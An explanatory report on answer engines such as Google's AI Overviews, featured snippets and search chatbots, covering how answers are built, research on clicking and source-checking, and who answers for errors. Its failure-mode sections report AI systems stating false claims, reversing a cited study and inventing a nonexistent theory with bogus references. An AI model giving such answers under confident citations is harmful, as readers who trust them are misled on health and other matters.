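# Answer engines: how they change users' checking of sources, and who is responsible for errors

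## What is an answer engine, and what does it mean to check an answer?

An answer engine is a search engine or chatbot that replies to a question with an answer it has written or selected, usually with links to sources. Google's search engine gradually became one as the company placed more answers above its list of links. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot are also answer engines when they search the web before replying. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes the change as a move from navigation, in which people choose from a list of sources, to synthesis, in which they read one answer. A finished answer lets people skip the work of judging sources, which they have to do to get an answer from a list, and a wrong answer can harm them or others.

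According to Pichai (2026) in *I/O 2026*, Google's generated summaries had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, and its conversational AI Mode had more than 1 billion. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's separate chatbot app passed 1 billion monthly users in October. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users for the company as a whole, a figure that does not separate search from other uses.

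### The forms an answer can take

A search engine responds to a query with a results page. In its oldest form, this page is a ranked list, the "ten blue links", with a short extract under each title. By 2024, according to the technology news site 9to5Google (2024), Google had added shopping results, knowledge panels, featured snippets and AI Overviews on top of that list. Most of these can serve as direct answers, which are replies on the results page that can satisfy the user without a click.

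A knowledge panel is a box of short facts about a person, a place or a company. Google fills it from the Knowledge Graph, its own database of facts.

A featured snippet is a passage copied from one web page and shown in a box above the other results. Google's *Featured snippets and your website* describes the format as an ordinary search result reversed, with the descriptive text before the link. Where technically possible, clicking the snippet takes the user straight to the relevant passage, which makes it easy to compare the copied text with its surroundings. Google defended the format by arguing that a list of links works less well on phones and for spoken queries.

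An AI Overview is a summary of several web pages that Google generates and shows with links on its results page. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes the summary, in wording that may not match any of the pages. Overviews appear without users asking for them, and users cannot turn the feature off, according to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. After searching, they can pick a "Web" filter that leaves only text links. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, think this default placement is important because people choose to open a chatbot but come across an Overview during an ordinary search, and may not realise that a machine wrote it.

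AI Mode, which Google introduced as an opt-in experiment in March 2025, replaces the list with a longer generated reply and lets the user ask follow-up questions. It answers far more queries than AI Overviews do. The two may run on different models, so the same question can produce different text and links. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) announced in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had combined the two into one search experience, and a user can now expand an Overview and continue from it in conversation.

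Chatbots that search the web come last in this order and least resemble the ranked list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Microsoft all offer one. A chatbot's reply normally has no list of other results beneath it. The model may also answer from its training data without searching, which leaves the reader with no cited page to compare the answer with.

### From query to answer

Google has published a fair amount about how its generated answers come about, mostly for website owners. Its account breaks down into six steps.

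1. A person enters a query. The wording affects everything that follows. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) concedes that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may bring different answers.

2. Google's software determines whether to show a generated answer. The company's stated test is whether the answer would add something to the ordinary results and whether confidence in its quality is high. Google tries to hold Overviews back on dangerous or highly sensitive topics, and on "data voids", its term for queries about which the web holds little good material. For breaking news they may not appear. It does not publish the thresholds. In the spring of 2026 Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries and got an Overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

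3. The system retrieves pages. It often sends out several related searches at once, a technique that Google calls query fan-out. For a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra searches might cover the best herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. A page can serve as a supporting link only if Google has indexed it and may show an extract from it.

4. The language model composes a reply from the retrieved material. Engineers call the combination of steps three and four retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The model may draw on several pages for one sentence, and the result can be a statement that none of them contains.

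5. The system attaches links. Google's *AI features and your website* adds that the models go on finding supporting pages while they are generating the response. A link beside a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the sentence came from that page.

6. The answer goes onto the results page, above the other results and in some cases above Google's own advertisements. Long Overviews appear cut short until the user clicks "Show more".

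In practice, the steps are probably less neatly ordered. Whether Google displays an answer depends on confidence in the response, which suggests that some of the decision in step two happens after the model has drafted something. For a chatbot, step two is instead the decision whether to search the web or answer from training data.

A featured snippet lacks the fourth step and has no separate fifth step, because Google's software picks one passage from one page and shows it with its link. Since the passage is copied, the snippet can hardly misstate its source unless the page is later edited. It can still answer a different question from the one the user asked, omit a qualification in the next sentence, or repeat a mistake on the page. A generated answer can fail in these ways too, and the composing step adds the risk that the answer contains something its sources do not.

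### Clicking and verifying

Verification means comparing an answer with its cited source, or with an independent one, before relying on it. On its help page, Google advises users to check important information in more than one place by opening the supporting links and trying other search results. It also suggests asking several versions of the question, but this is a weaker check because it compares the engine with itself. Conflicting answers are a useful warning, but answers may agree only because they rest on the same pages.

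Researchers can count clicks easily, but clicks don't reliably measure checking, because people can check an answer without clicking and can click for other reasons. They may want to read further, buy something or book a ticket, and Google has trained AI Mode to add links where a user is likely to want to finish a task on another site. Those links are a convenience and have no bearing on whether the answer is right. Google also reports that people who click through from a page with an AI Overview tend to spend longer on the site they reach, but they could be reading further without comparing anything with the answer.

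A reader can also check an answer without clicking, by comparing it with the other results on the page. For example, an AI Overview might give a museum's closing time as six o'clock, while the extract from the museum's own site, two results down, gives five. A reader who notices the difference has checked the answer. This kind of check is less useful when the Overview drew on the same results. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same query. The rest did appear there, so an Overview may agree with a result below it only because it was built from that result.

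In search research, a zero-click search is one that ends without a visit to any outside page. It is called good abandonment if the user didn't click because they already had what they needed. A search log shows that the user didn't click, but not why. They may have read a correct answer, compared three extracts, or given up. They may also have believed a false answer and left satisfied, which looks the same in the log as good abandonment. Experiments have found that people click less when a summary appears, but this doesn't by itself show that they verify less. To measure verification, researchers have to find out what people compared.

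### Three ways an answer can fail

An answer can fail because the claim is false, because the cited page does not support it, or because the cited page is wrong. These failures overlap, since a false claim usually results from one of the other two, but they call for different checks. Checking claim support means checking whether the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it, which does not establish whether the claim is true.

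| The claim | The cited page | What a check would show |
|---|---|---|
| False | Does not contain the claim, or contradicts it | Reading the cited page reveals the problem |
| False | Contains the claim and is wrong | The cited page appears to confirm the answer, and only an independent source corrects it |
| True | Does not contain the claim | The reader finds no support and may reject something true |

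Aral and colleagues recount an example of the top row, which the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington had noted. According to a Google answer, women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study it referred to had found the higher risk among women who opted out of an abortion. The source was sound, and anyone who opened it and read it carefully could have seen that the answer had reversed the finding.

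In their audit, Xu and colleagues further divide unsupported claims into those that the cited page contradicts and those that it does not address. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but a claim that the page does not address is harder to judge because it may still be true. The evidence may be elsewhere, or even in a part of the same page that the auditors' software could not retrieve.

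Google's well-known advice to eat rocks for their nutrients belongs in the middle row. It came from a satirical article, and the suggestion to glue cheese to pizza came from a joke on a forum. A reader who followed either link would have found the claim there, and would have avoided the error only by recognising the joke. Google's *AI Overviews*, a 2024 post about the feature's errors, argues that Overviews generally do not make things up and usually go wrong for other reasons, such as misreading a query. That defence is incomplete, because an answer can follow its source faithfully and still be false.

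Some failures combine several faults. When testers asked about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist, Perplexity and the Arc search engine confidently described it and gave bogus references. Other cases don't fit the scheme well. A Google search for the "beneficial effects of nicotine" returned a list that included better mood and concentration. Each item might be true and have a source, so an audit that tests claims one at a time would pass the list, even though it could mislead a reader by leaving out the harms.

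The distinction also affects what it is fair to expect of readers. Overreliance means acting on a wrong answer that the user could have recognised as wrong by checking. Someone who acted on the reversed abortion finding without opening the study clearly fits this definition. The definition fits less well when someone opened the cited page, found the claim there and stopped, because only a further search would have exposed the error.

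### Who might answer for an error

When a wrong answer does harm, the parties to consider are the engine's operator, the cited source, the reader, and the person or firm the answer is about.

The operator controls every step after the query, including whether to show a generated answer. Its legal position depends on how the law classifies the result. An intermediary, which carries or points to other people's content, is liable for that content only under limited conditions. These protections do not cover own content, meaning statements that the law attributes to the operator. A ranked link fits the intermediary category well. A generated answer is harder to classify because its facts may come from other people's pages, while the operator's model writes the sentences.

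The publisher of a cited page plays no part in writing the answer. It may be responsible for an error that the engine repeated, or it may be harmed when the engine attributes to it something it never published. Publishers have some control over whether they appear in answers. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of a setting that lets a site withdraw from generated answers without losing its rank in ordinary results, though the site loses any traffic those answers would have sent.

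The reader is the only one of the four who can stop a particular error when the answer is used. Google warns readers that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and leaves the double-checking to them. Readers cannot switch the feature off, so the warning carries less weight than it would for a product they had chosen.

The person or firm an answer describes has the weakest position. They did not enter the query and may never learn that the answer exists. Google says in its rules for featured snippets that it may remove unsupported statements, presented as fact, that accuse people or groups of serious malevolent acts. That rule would not cover a false report that a restaurant has closed, though anyone who sees the report can send feedback. Checking protects the customer who does it, but the restaurant still loses the business of everyone who does not check.

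## What did research on direct answers and featured snippets find before generative search?

Search engines gave direct answers long before language models could write them. Information Today's *Just Get Me the Answer, Please* (2005) reported that by April 2005 several already supplied weather forecasts, stock quotes, definitions and flight information. Over the next fifteen years or so, researchers studied how these answers, and later featured snippets, affected how people search. Many of the questions researchers now ask about AI Overviews and chatbots come from that work.

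### Why a missing click became ambiguous

Search companies had long used clicks to judge their results. When someone clicked on nothing, engineers counted the query as abandoned and usually blamed the results. *Addressing People's Information Needs Directly in a Web Search Result Page* (Chilton and Teevan, 2011) cites work by Hassan and colleagues, who found that abandoned search sessions had only a 10% chance of being successful. But people may also click on nothing because the results page has already answered their question, such as what time it is in Beijing.

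In 2009, Li, Huffman and Tokuda introduced the idea of good abandonment, in which a user leaves without clicking because the results page answered their query. They used query logs to estimate how common it might be. According to Chilton and Teevan, they found that nearly half of abandoned queries returned an answer that could have met the user's need without a click, though the rate varied greatly with the user's country and point of entry to the search engine. The estimate does not show how many of these users were satisfied.

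Chilton and Teevan studied how answers affected clicks on the results beneath them. They used a week of Bing's logs from August 2010, with more than 200 million queries from 8 million users in the United States, and compared 15 kinds of answer. For each kind, they measured how often people clicked only on the answer and how often they clicked only on ordinary results, relative to the average for all 15. Dictionary answers drew 0.31 times the average number of clicks, and the results below them drew 0.30 times the average. Currency conversions showed the same pattern less strongly. The researchers concluded that these answers were "cannibalizing" clicks, because people had read what they needed and stopped. Answers made up of Twitter posts also drew few clicks, but the results beneath them drew 1.67 times the average, probably because people were looking for something else.

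This evidence is suggestive, but it compares different kinds of answer. People who look up a word may click less than people who look up an airline, whatever Bing shows them. To find out whether the answer itself affects clicking, researchers need to compare people who see an answer with similar people who don't, as a 2026 click experiment did for generated summaries.

Since clicks had become unreliable, Chilton and Teevan proposed measuring repeat use instead. If the same people keep triggering the weather answer, they presumably find it useful. Popular answers will recur by chance, so the researchers corrected for popularity by fitting a curve, f(x) = axᵏ, to the number of users who triggered a given kind of answer x times. In this formula, *a* reflects how common the answer is and *k* describes how steeply the curve falls. A *k* closer to zero means that more users came back. The value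 of *k* was −2.15 for weather, −2.52 for dictionary definitions and −3.45 for short factual answers.

Repeat use was also ambiguous. Twitter answers scored −2.28, almost as well as weather, but people mostly triggered them with queries such as "youtube" and "american airlines", which they had probably typed to reach a website. Returning for the answer itself shows only that people value it. Someone who looked up a wrong exchange rate every morning would count as a satisfied user. Zhou and Liu (2023) raised the difficulty again for a company's internal search engine in *Beyond Accurate Answers*, and researchers were still proposing a new metric for good abandonment in 2026.

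### Where people look when there is an answer

Logs record clicks but not what people read. In *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes of 30 people in a laboratory as they looked for answers to 20 questions taken from real Bing queries. Half the questions asked for simple facts, such as the largest cities in Australia, and half needed a longer explanation, such as what can cause a rash.

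Six participants saw ten ordinary results and no answer. Twelve saw a single answer above the same ten results, which was useful for half of their questions and on topic but unhelpful for the rest. For example, one unhelpful answer to a question about the difference between Medicare and Medicaid warned about callers asking for financial information. The remaining twelve participants saw five answers they could page through. All participants could open the results and read the pages.

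| Average per question | No answer | One useful answer | One useless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 103.9 s | 86.5 s | 88.6 s |
| Time looking at the results page | 12.5 s | 19.2 s | 17.2 s |
| Time on pages opened from it | 84.5 s | 54.5 s | 60.3 s |
| Results clicked | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Searches without a click | 1.7% | 14.2% | 5.0% |

When an answer appeared at the top of the results page, people spent longer on that page and much less time on the pages it linked to. A useful answer took up about half of the time they spent looking at the results page, compared with 31% for an ordinary top result.

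The quality of the answer made a difference, but less than its presence did. People looked at useful answers for 9.5 seconds and at useless ones for 6.5, then moved down to the ordinary results sooner, so they evidently noticed when an answer was no help. Yet people shown useless answers still clicked less and read less on other sites than people who saw no answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that users sometimes over-trust the answer box, since 5% of searches with a useless answer (6 of 120) ended without a click, compared with 2 of 120 without an answer. These counts are too small to be strong evidence.

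The experiment has other limits. The group without an answer had only six people, so a few unusually thorough readers could account for part of the gap. The drop in total time was statistically significant for useful answers but not for useless ones. Participants' ratings of their own success did not differ significantly between the groups. Most importantly, useless answers differ from false ones because readers can see that a warning about phone calls doesn't explain Medicare, while a false answer may look exactly like a true one.

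### Wrong snippets on medical questions

*Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022) directly tested the effect of false answers. The researchers asked 96 people in the United Kingdom four medical questions each, including whether melatonin helps with jet lag and whether traction helps low back pain. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence on a treatment. The researchers chose questions that most people in a small preliminary survey had been unsure about.

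For each question, participants gave an answer and said how confident they were. They then saw a results page, rated the credibility of all ten items on it, and answered again. They could not open the linked pages. Each participant saw four kinds of results page, one per question. One kind had ten ordinary results. The other three had nine ordinary results below a snippet that was correct, wrong, or opposed to the participant's first answer. Overall, correct and incorrect results were balanced.

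| Top of the page | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before (out of 7) | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary result | 69.8% | 65.6% | 3.61 | 4.41 |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% | 3.54 | 4.89 |
| Wrong snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% | 3.36 | 4.89 |
| Snippet opposed to the first answer | 60.4% | 54.2% | 3.53 | 4.57 |

A wrong snippet cut the share of correct answers almost in half. The published figures imply that 33 people moved from a right answer to a wrong one and 4 moved the other way. Bink and colleagues express this as a Cohen's g of −0.39, where 0 means changes of mind were evenly split and −0.5 or 0.5 means they all went one way. For a correct snippet, g was 0.21.

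The opposing snippets helped people who had started out wrong and misled people who had started out right. Over half of the participants in this condition changed their answer, but accuracy fell only slightly because roughly equal numbers changed each way.

The paper's significance tests overstate the evidence because they appear to count each answer ten times, once for every item on the page. When each answer counts once, the drop after a wrong snippet is still clear (McNemar's χ² is about 21). The evidence for the gain after a correct snippet is weaker (χ² is about 5), and the changes in the other two conditions are no longer significant.

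Participants' confidence rose in every condition, and they ended up exactly as confident after a wrong snippet as after a correct one, so they could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to check. After a wrong snippet, 80% of the participants who were unsure at the start gave a wrong answer, compared with 44% of those who were more confident. This difference is worrying because people who search for medical information are often unsure about it.

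Participants rated the credibility of featured snippets at an average of 7.8 on an eleven-point scale, compared with 6.5 for an ordinary result in the same position. But they rated wrong snippets higher than correct ones, at 8.5 compared with 6.8. The researchers used only one correct and one wrong passage per question, so the wrong passages may have been clearer or come from more respectable-looking sites. The result therefore doesn't show that people find false answers more convincing in general, but it does show that high credibility ratings were not a sign of accuracy in this study.

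The snippets had no visible effect on how believable participants found the other results on the page, though a wrong snippet did change their answer to the medical question. In all four conditions, their ratings of those results matched the evidence only about a third of the time.

### Snippets on debated questions

Many searches, unlike medical questions of this kind, have no correct answer. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, chose three debated claims: that obesity is a disease, that intellectual property rights should exist, and that students should have to wear school uniforms. They recruited 256 people and kept the 182 who had no strong opinion on at least one of the claims.

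Each participant saw one results page on one topic. A featured snippet at the top argued for or against the claim, and the nine results below it alternated between the two sides. All the results came from sources the researchers judged credible, and this time participants could open them. The 12 versions of the page, four for each topic, differed in which side the snippet took and the type of reason it gave. The researchers sorted reasons into seven types, such as moral, economic and functional. For example, the argument that uniforms improve grades is functional because it is about what works.

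Participants rated their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after reading a snippet. Those who read a snippet in favour of the claim moved 0.55 points towards it on average, and those who read one against it moved 0.28 points away. The difference between the groups is statistically clear and fairly large by the conventions of the field (Cohen's d = 0.70), but it is less than one point on the scale. Few people reversed their position. Among those who leaned slightly one way and read a snippet arguing the other way, 14% changed their view to match it.

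Some participants also adopted the snippet's reasoning. Of the 99 people who had not given the snippet's type of reason beforehand and who explained their view clearly enough to classify, 32 gave it afterwards. Bink and colleagues compare this 32% with the 14% expected if people chose among the seven types of reason at random, but they concede that this is a strong assumption. Moral arguments, for example, might be far more common than ecological ones whatever the snippet contains.

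A more serious weakness is that every page had a snippet. No one read the same text as an ordinary first result, so the effect may have come from the text's position rather than the snippet box.

Only 18% of participants opened any result, and about half of all clicks went to the page behind the snippet. The rest still put a fair amount of thought into their written explanations, and some weighed the sources. One participant wrote that the snippet did not seem to come from a reputable source, and reported finding many reliable sources that seemed to reject the idea of obesity as a disease. Another mentioned a newspaper article about how the body responds to overeating. A third wrote that search results would not change their mind "without further investigation". Participants who spent more time on the task adopted the snippet's type of reason slightly more often than those who spent less,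 although that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also looked at what Google showed for the same three topics and found a snippet that took one side on each. The snippet on school uniforms gave only one side of a Britannica article that presents arguments for and against. Google had copied the passage accurately, but a reader would have had to open the article to find the other side.

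### The dilemma of the direct answer

In *The dilemma of the direct answer*, Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2020) describe a shift from lists of sources to a single recommended source, and then to an answer extracted from that source, which users seem to prefer. They warn that this change has greater downsides for both users and developers than one might expect.

Direct answers save users time and effort, but they also make users more likely to accept an error and leave them with fewer possibilities to consider. A single answer hides disagreement between sources and other meanings of the question, which a list of ten results shows at a glance. Users can still compare sources by reading further, but then they lose the time the answer saved. The problem is worst with voice assistants, which usually read out one answer and give no sign that others exist.

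Developers face a similar problem to users. An engine that returns only a list will disappoint people who want an answer. An engine that gives an answer has to pick one, even for questions that have no single good answer, and its mistakes become more conspicuous and influential. Developers also lose information, partly because clicks become ambiguous, as Chilton and Teevan describe.

In 2017, when people asked Google's Home speaker whether Barack Obama was planning a coup, it read out a passage from a conspiracy website that presented the coup as a real possibility. A search about American presidents in the Ku Klux Klan brought up a snippet that named several presidents as members without good evidence. Google replied that its snippets automatically matched queries with content from other people's sites, and that it removed those that broke its policies when it learned of them. That April,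 it added a feedback form to snippets and revised its instructions to the people who rate its search results. Google later gave a milder example itself, an answer about sundials that it had shown for a search on how the Romans told the time at night.

The coup and Klan snippets repeated bad sources, as the advice to eat rocks later did, while the sundial snippet answered a different question.

The experiments support the convenience half of the argument fairly well. Wu's participants finished faster and reported more satisfaction when they had a useful answer. In *Direct Answers for Search Queries in the Long Tail*, Bernstein, Teevan and colleagues (2012) used paid crowd workers to help write answers to thousands of less common questions, such as what can replace molasses in a recipe. In their study of 361 people, these answers raised participants' ratings of search quality and their ability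 to find what they needed without clicking.

The claim about lost comparison also holds up, but the loss can't come only from people failing to look further down the page. Wu's participants looked at slightly fewer ordinary results when a useful answer appeared. In the medical experiment, however, participants had to rate all ten items on the page, and a wrong snippet still misled many of them. Many looked at conflicting results and accepted the answer in the box, perhaps because they had no better way to choose between short extracts that they could not open.

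*Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) reports a simulation of two kinds of user. The "lazy" user accepts the first result that answers yes or no, and the "diligent" user reads three such results and goes with the majority. The diligent user gained little from the extra reading because the top answer was usually enough, but between 10% and 15% of the responses on the results pages were wrong.

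In the medical experiment, a correct snippet raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 30. By a rough calculation, snippets would have to be right a little over two-thirds of the time to leave people better informed on average, and an error rate of 10% to 15% is well within that limit. The true threshold could be quite different, because the experiment used hard questions and participants could not open a source. An average also ignores how serious the errors are. One person who gives up an effective treatment may lose far more than several others gain from learning that melatonin works. Still, the calculation suggests that the case against direct answers depends less on their average accuracy than on what happens to people who get a wrong one and whether they have any reason to suspect it.

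### What should carry over to generated text

Some of these findings probably apply to AI Overviews as well as snippets, because they depend on where the answer appears and on how complete it looks. People are likely to read the top of the page first and spend less time on the sites it links to. Readers who know little about a subject have little knowledge to check a wrong answer against, whether Google copied the answer or generated it. Clicks are also as hard to interpret for AI Overviews as for snippets.

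*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the medical experiment to generated text. The researchers gave each of 261 people one of three questions from the earlier study and let them search freely and open pages. For those who saw an AI Overview, the researchers had instructed the model to answer wrongly whenever someone tried to get a direct answer to the medical question. Some participants also had a chatbot that coached them in evaluating sources but would not answer the question. The coaching did not significantly improve their answers or make them search more. This fits the earlier finding that showing people other results is not enough to protect them from a wrong one.

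Other findings may not apply to Overviews because they depend on a snippet being a quotation from one page. Some participants in the study of debated topics used the publisher's reputation to decide what to believe. An Overview that draws on five sites gives them no single reputation to judge. Readers may even trust a sentence because the Overview cites a hospital's website, when the sentence came from another site. Checking an Overview also takes more work, since readers may have to compare it with several passages instead of one.

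Wu's finding that people move on quickly from useless answers may also apply less to generated answers. A copied passage can be obviously irrelevant, like the warning about phone calls, but a language model writes its reply to fit the question, so a useless answer may still read like a good one.

On debated questions, generated summaries could be better than snippets. A snippet from the Britannica article had room for only one side, whereas a summary can describe both, and a balanced summary might not sway people's opinions as the one-sided snippets did. We can't tell from the earlier experiments, because none of them included an answer that gave both sides. They also never showed a snippet and a generated summary on the same page. Google has done this, sometimes with answers that contradict each other, which gives readers who notice the conflict an added reason to check the sources.

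## Do people visit fewer sources when a generated summary appears?

People click through to fewer websites from Google when an AI Overview appears. The best evidence comes from an experiment that removed Overviews from some people's searches without their noticing. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), an April draft, estimated that an Overview cuts clicks to outside websites by 38%. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) revised the estimate to 39.8%. Browsing records and Wikipedia's traffic also suggest that people visit fewer sources, but they are weaker evidence that the summaries are the cause. It is much harder to tell whether people who click less also check sources less.

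### An experiment that hid the summaries

In January 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use a desktop computer, with Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed an extension that recorded their searches, clicks and scrolling for two weeks. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 3,710 people began the screening survey and 1,065 ended up in the study.

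The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three groups. For 396 people, Google looked as usual. For 374, the extension removed every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 went to AI Mode whenever they searched. In the first two groups, over 95% said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the study.

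The extension had to detect an Overview before removing it, so the researchers could limit their comparison to searches for which Google had produced one. Only one of the two groups saw these Overviews. About 41% of searches produced an Overview.

| Searches with an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside clicks per search, April draft | 0.38 | 0.61 | 38% fewer |
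| Outside clicks per search, June revision | 0.37 | 0.62 | 39.8% fewer |
| Zero-click searches, April draft | 72% | 54% | 33% more |
| Zero-click searches, June revision | 73% | 54% | 34.5% more |

An outside click is a click on an unpaid link to another website. The percentages in the last column are relative to the page without an Overview, so the first is (0.61 − 0.38) ÷ 0.61. With an Overview, 18 or 19 more searches in every hundred ended without a visit. More than half ended that way even without one, so Overviews made an already common outcome more common.

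For searches without an Overview, the extension had nothing to remove, and the two groups clicked at about the same rate (0.63 and 0.66 in the April draft). A large gap would have suggested that the groups differed in some other way. In the June revision, the effect was clear for searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. The researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero for searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, but they had far fewer of these.

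The effect also held when the researchers swapped the groups. Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that about 60% of participants kept the extension after their final payment. The researchers then hid Overviews from people who had been seeing them and restored them for the others.

*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026) registered its main outcomes in advance. It had fewer participants than the 1,500 or so it aimed for, but this matters little for an effect this large, since by its own calculation 125 people per group would have been enough to detect a change of five percentage points. A more serious limit is that all participants were fairly active desktop users who had agreed to let researchers track their browsing. Phone users may behave differently, especially since an Overview fills more of a small screen.

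### Position on the page

Google placed 87% of the Overviews in the study above all the ordinary results, and these accounted for almost the whole effect. People made 0.32 outside clicks per search when an Overview appeared at the top, compared with 0.60 when the extension hid it. When the Overview was lower down, they made 0.68 clicks with it visible and 0.69 with it hidden. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, drawing 0.12 per search when the Overview above it was visible, compared with 0.23 when it was hidden. This fits the eye-tracking work on direct answers, in which people spent longer on the results page and less time on the sites it linked to.

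Agarwal and Sen randomised whether people saw an Overview but not where it appeared on the page, so they warn against concluding that moving Overviews down would restore the lost visits. Google chose the position, and it may put an Overview at the top when a short answer is likely to be enough. Searches with the Overview at the top and those with it lower down drew similar numbers of clicks once the Overviews were removed, which suggests that people wanted to open pages about equally often in both. The two sets could still differ in how well a summary can replace the page. Measuring the effect of position would require showing the same Overview in different positions for the same kinds of query.

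### Satisfaction, and the AI Mode group

After two weeks, participants rated their experience of Google on five-point scales. Their ratings of overall satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding information were about the same whether or not they had been seeing Overviews. People who saw Overviews visited fewer websites, but this didn't seem to make them less satisfied.

Agarwal told Seufert that the survey could have missed small gains in convenience. Someone who saves twenty seconds with an Overview may well have forgotten it by the end of the following week. The survey could detect a large change, though, since people in the AI Mode group rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower than those who used Google as usual.

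The AI Mode group also clicked least, at 0.36 outside clicks per search compared with 0.53 in the ordinary group. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory, mainly because so many people left. Some uninstalled the extension, and others added a second one that forced Google to show a plain page of links. Those who stayed were probably more comfortable with AI Mode than those who left, so the comparison was no longer between randomly chosen groups. Searches are also hard to count in a conversation. The researchers counted each conversation, with all its clicks, as one search, which would tend to inflate AI Mode's click rate.

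These findings describe Google in January and February 2026, before the company combined Overviews and AI Mode into one experience in July. If people now move from an Overview into a conversation more often, the AI Mode figures may be a better guide to future behavior than their weak study design suggests.

### What browsing records show

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had already found that people clicked links less often in ordinary browsing when an AI Overview appeared. Its *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses data from 900 US adults who let an app record the pages they visited in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. The researchers reran the searches in April and found that 18% produced an AI Overview. They worked out what each person had done after a search by comparing the next address they visited with the links on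 the results page.

People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

These data cannot show that Overviews caused the difference, because the searches were different. Google produced an Overview for 53% of searches of ten words or more but only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types the name of their bank probably wants to visit its website. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg is more likely to get an Overview and less likely to click, but might not have clicked even without one.

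Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tried to reduce this problem with a statistical model that accounts for the length and form of each query and how often each person tends to click. The gap remained. For a very short query that wasn't a question, the odds of a click on a result were about half as high with an Overview. For an otherwise similar ten-word query, the published coefficients imply that the odds were about 40% lower. Such a model can only account for differences the researchers measured, and Chapekis and colleagues say they cannot make causal claims.

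Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives a rough idea of how misleading such a comparison might be. Among people who used Google as usual, there were 0.38 clicks per search with an Overview and 0.63 without one. That gap of 40% is almost the same as the experimental estimate. For zero-click searches, the gap was 22 percentage points, compared with an experimental estimate of 18. Differences between queries therefore exaggerated the effect only a little in that sample. Pew studied different people in a different year, but the similarity makes it less likely that such differences explain most of Pew's gap.

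The two studies also report clicks on the links inside Overviews differently. Agarwal and Sen found that these links drew about 8% of all clicks. Pew found that 1% of visits led to a click on one, but most visits led to no click at all. As a share of clicks on pages with an Overview, Pew's figure is roughly 11%.

Google rejected Pew's findings, criticising "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic" in a statement quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*. The article adds its own objection that 900 people and some 66,000 searches are a tiny fraction of Google's traffic. This objection is weak because a survey's precision depends on how many people are in it and how researchers chose them, and hardly at all on the size of the population.

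The other objection, that overviews change from week to week, is stronger. Some pages that had one in April may not have had one in March. If these classification errors were unrelated to clicking, they would have made the gap between the two groups look smaller. Changes in the links could also have hidden some real clicks, because a click on a link that had dropped off the page by April would not have matched. This may partly explain why Pew's click rates are so much lower than those in the experiment, and it is a reason to trust the ratio between 8% and 15% more than either number.

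### Search visits to Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured visits to Wikipedia from search. Google made Overviews standard in search in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin to do so in the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. The researchers therefore compared search visits to English articles with visits to the same articles in German or French from December 2023 to December 2024, using about half a million pairs of articles for each language.

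The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in visits to English articles with the change for their German counterparts. Before May 2024, the average English article in the German comparison received 4,222 search visits a month. Afterwards it received 3,559, or 84.3% as many. Its German counterpart fell from 624 to 557, keeping 89.2% of its visits. If the English articles had declined only as much as the German ones, they would have kept 89.2% too. They received roughly 5.5% fewer visits than that (84.3 ÷ 89.2 ≈ 0.945).

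The researchers' model does the same thing more carefully:

E[R] = exp(α + δ + β × English × Post)

*R* is an article's monthly search visits, α is its usual popularity in that language, δ is whatever affected both languages that month, and β is the extra change in English after the launch. When English was compared with German, β was −0.0561, a fall of 5.45%. When it was compared with French, the fall was 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the total loss at about 100 million visits a month.

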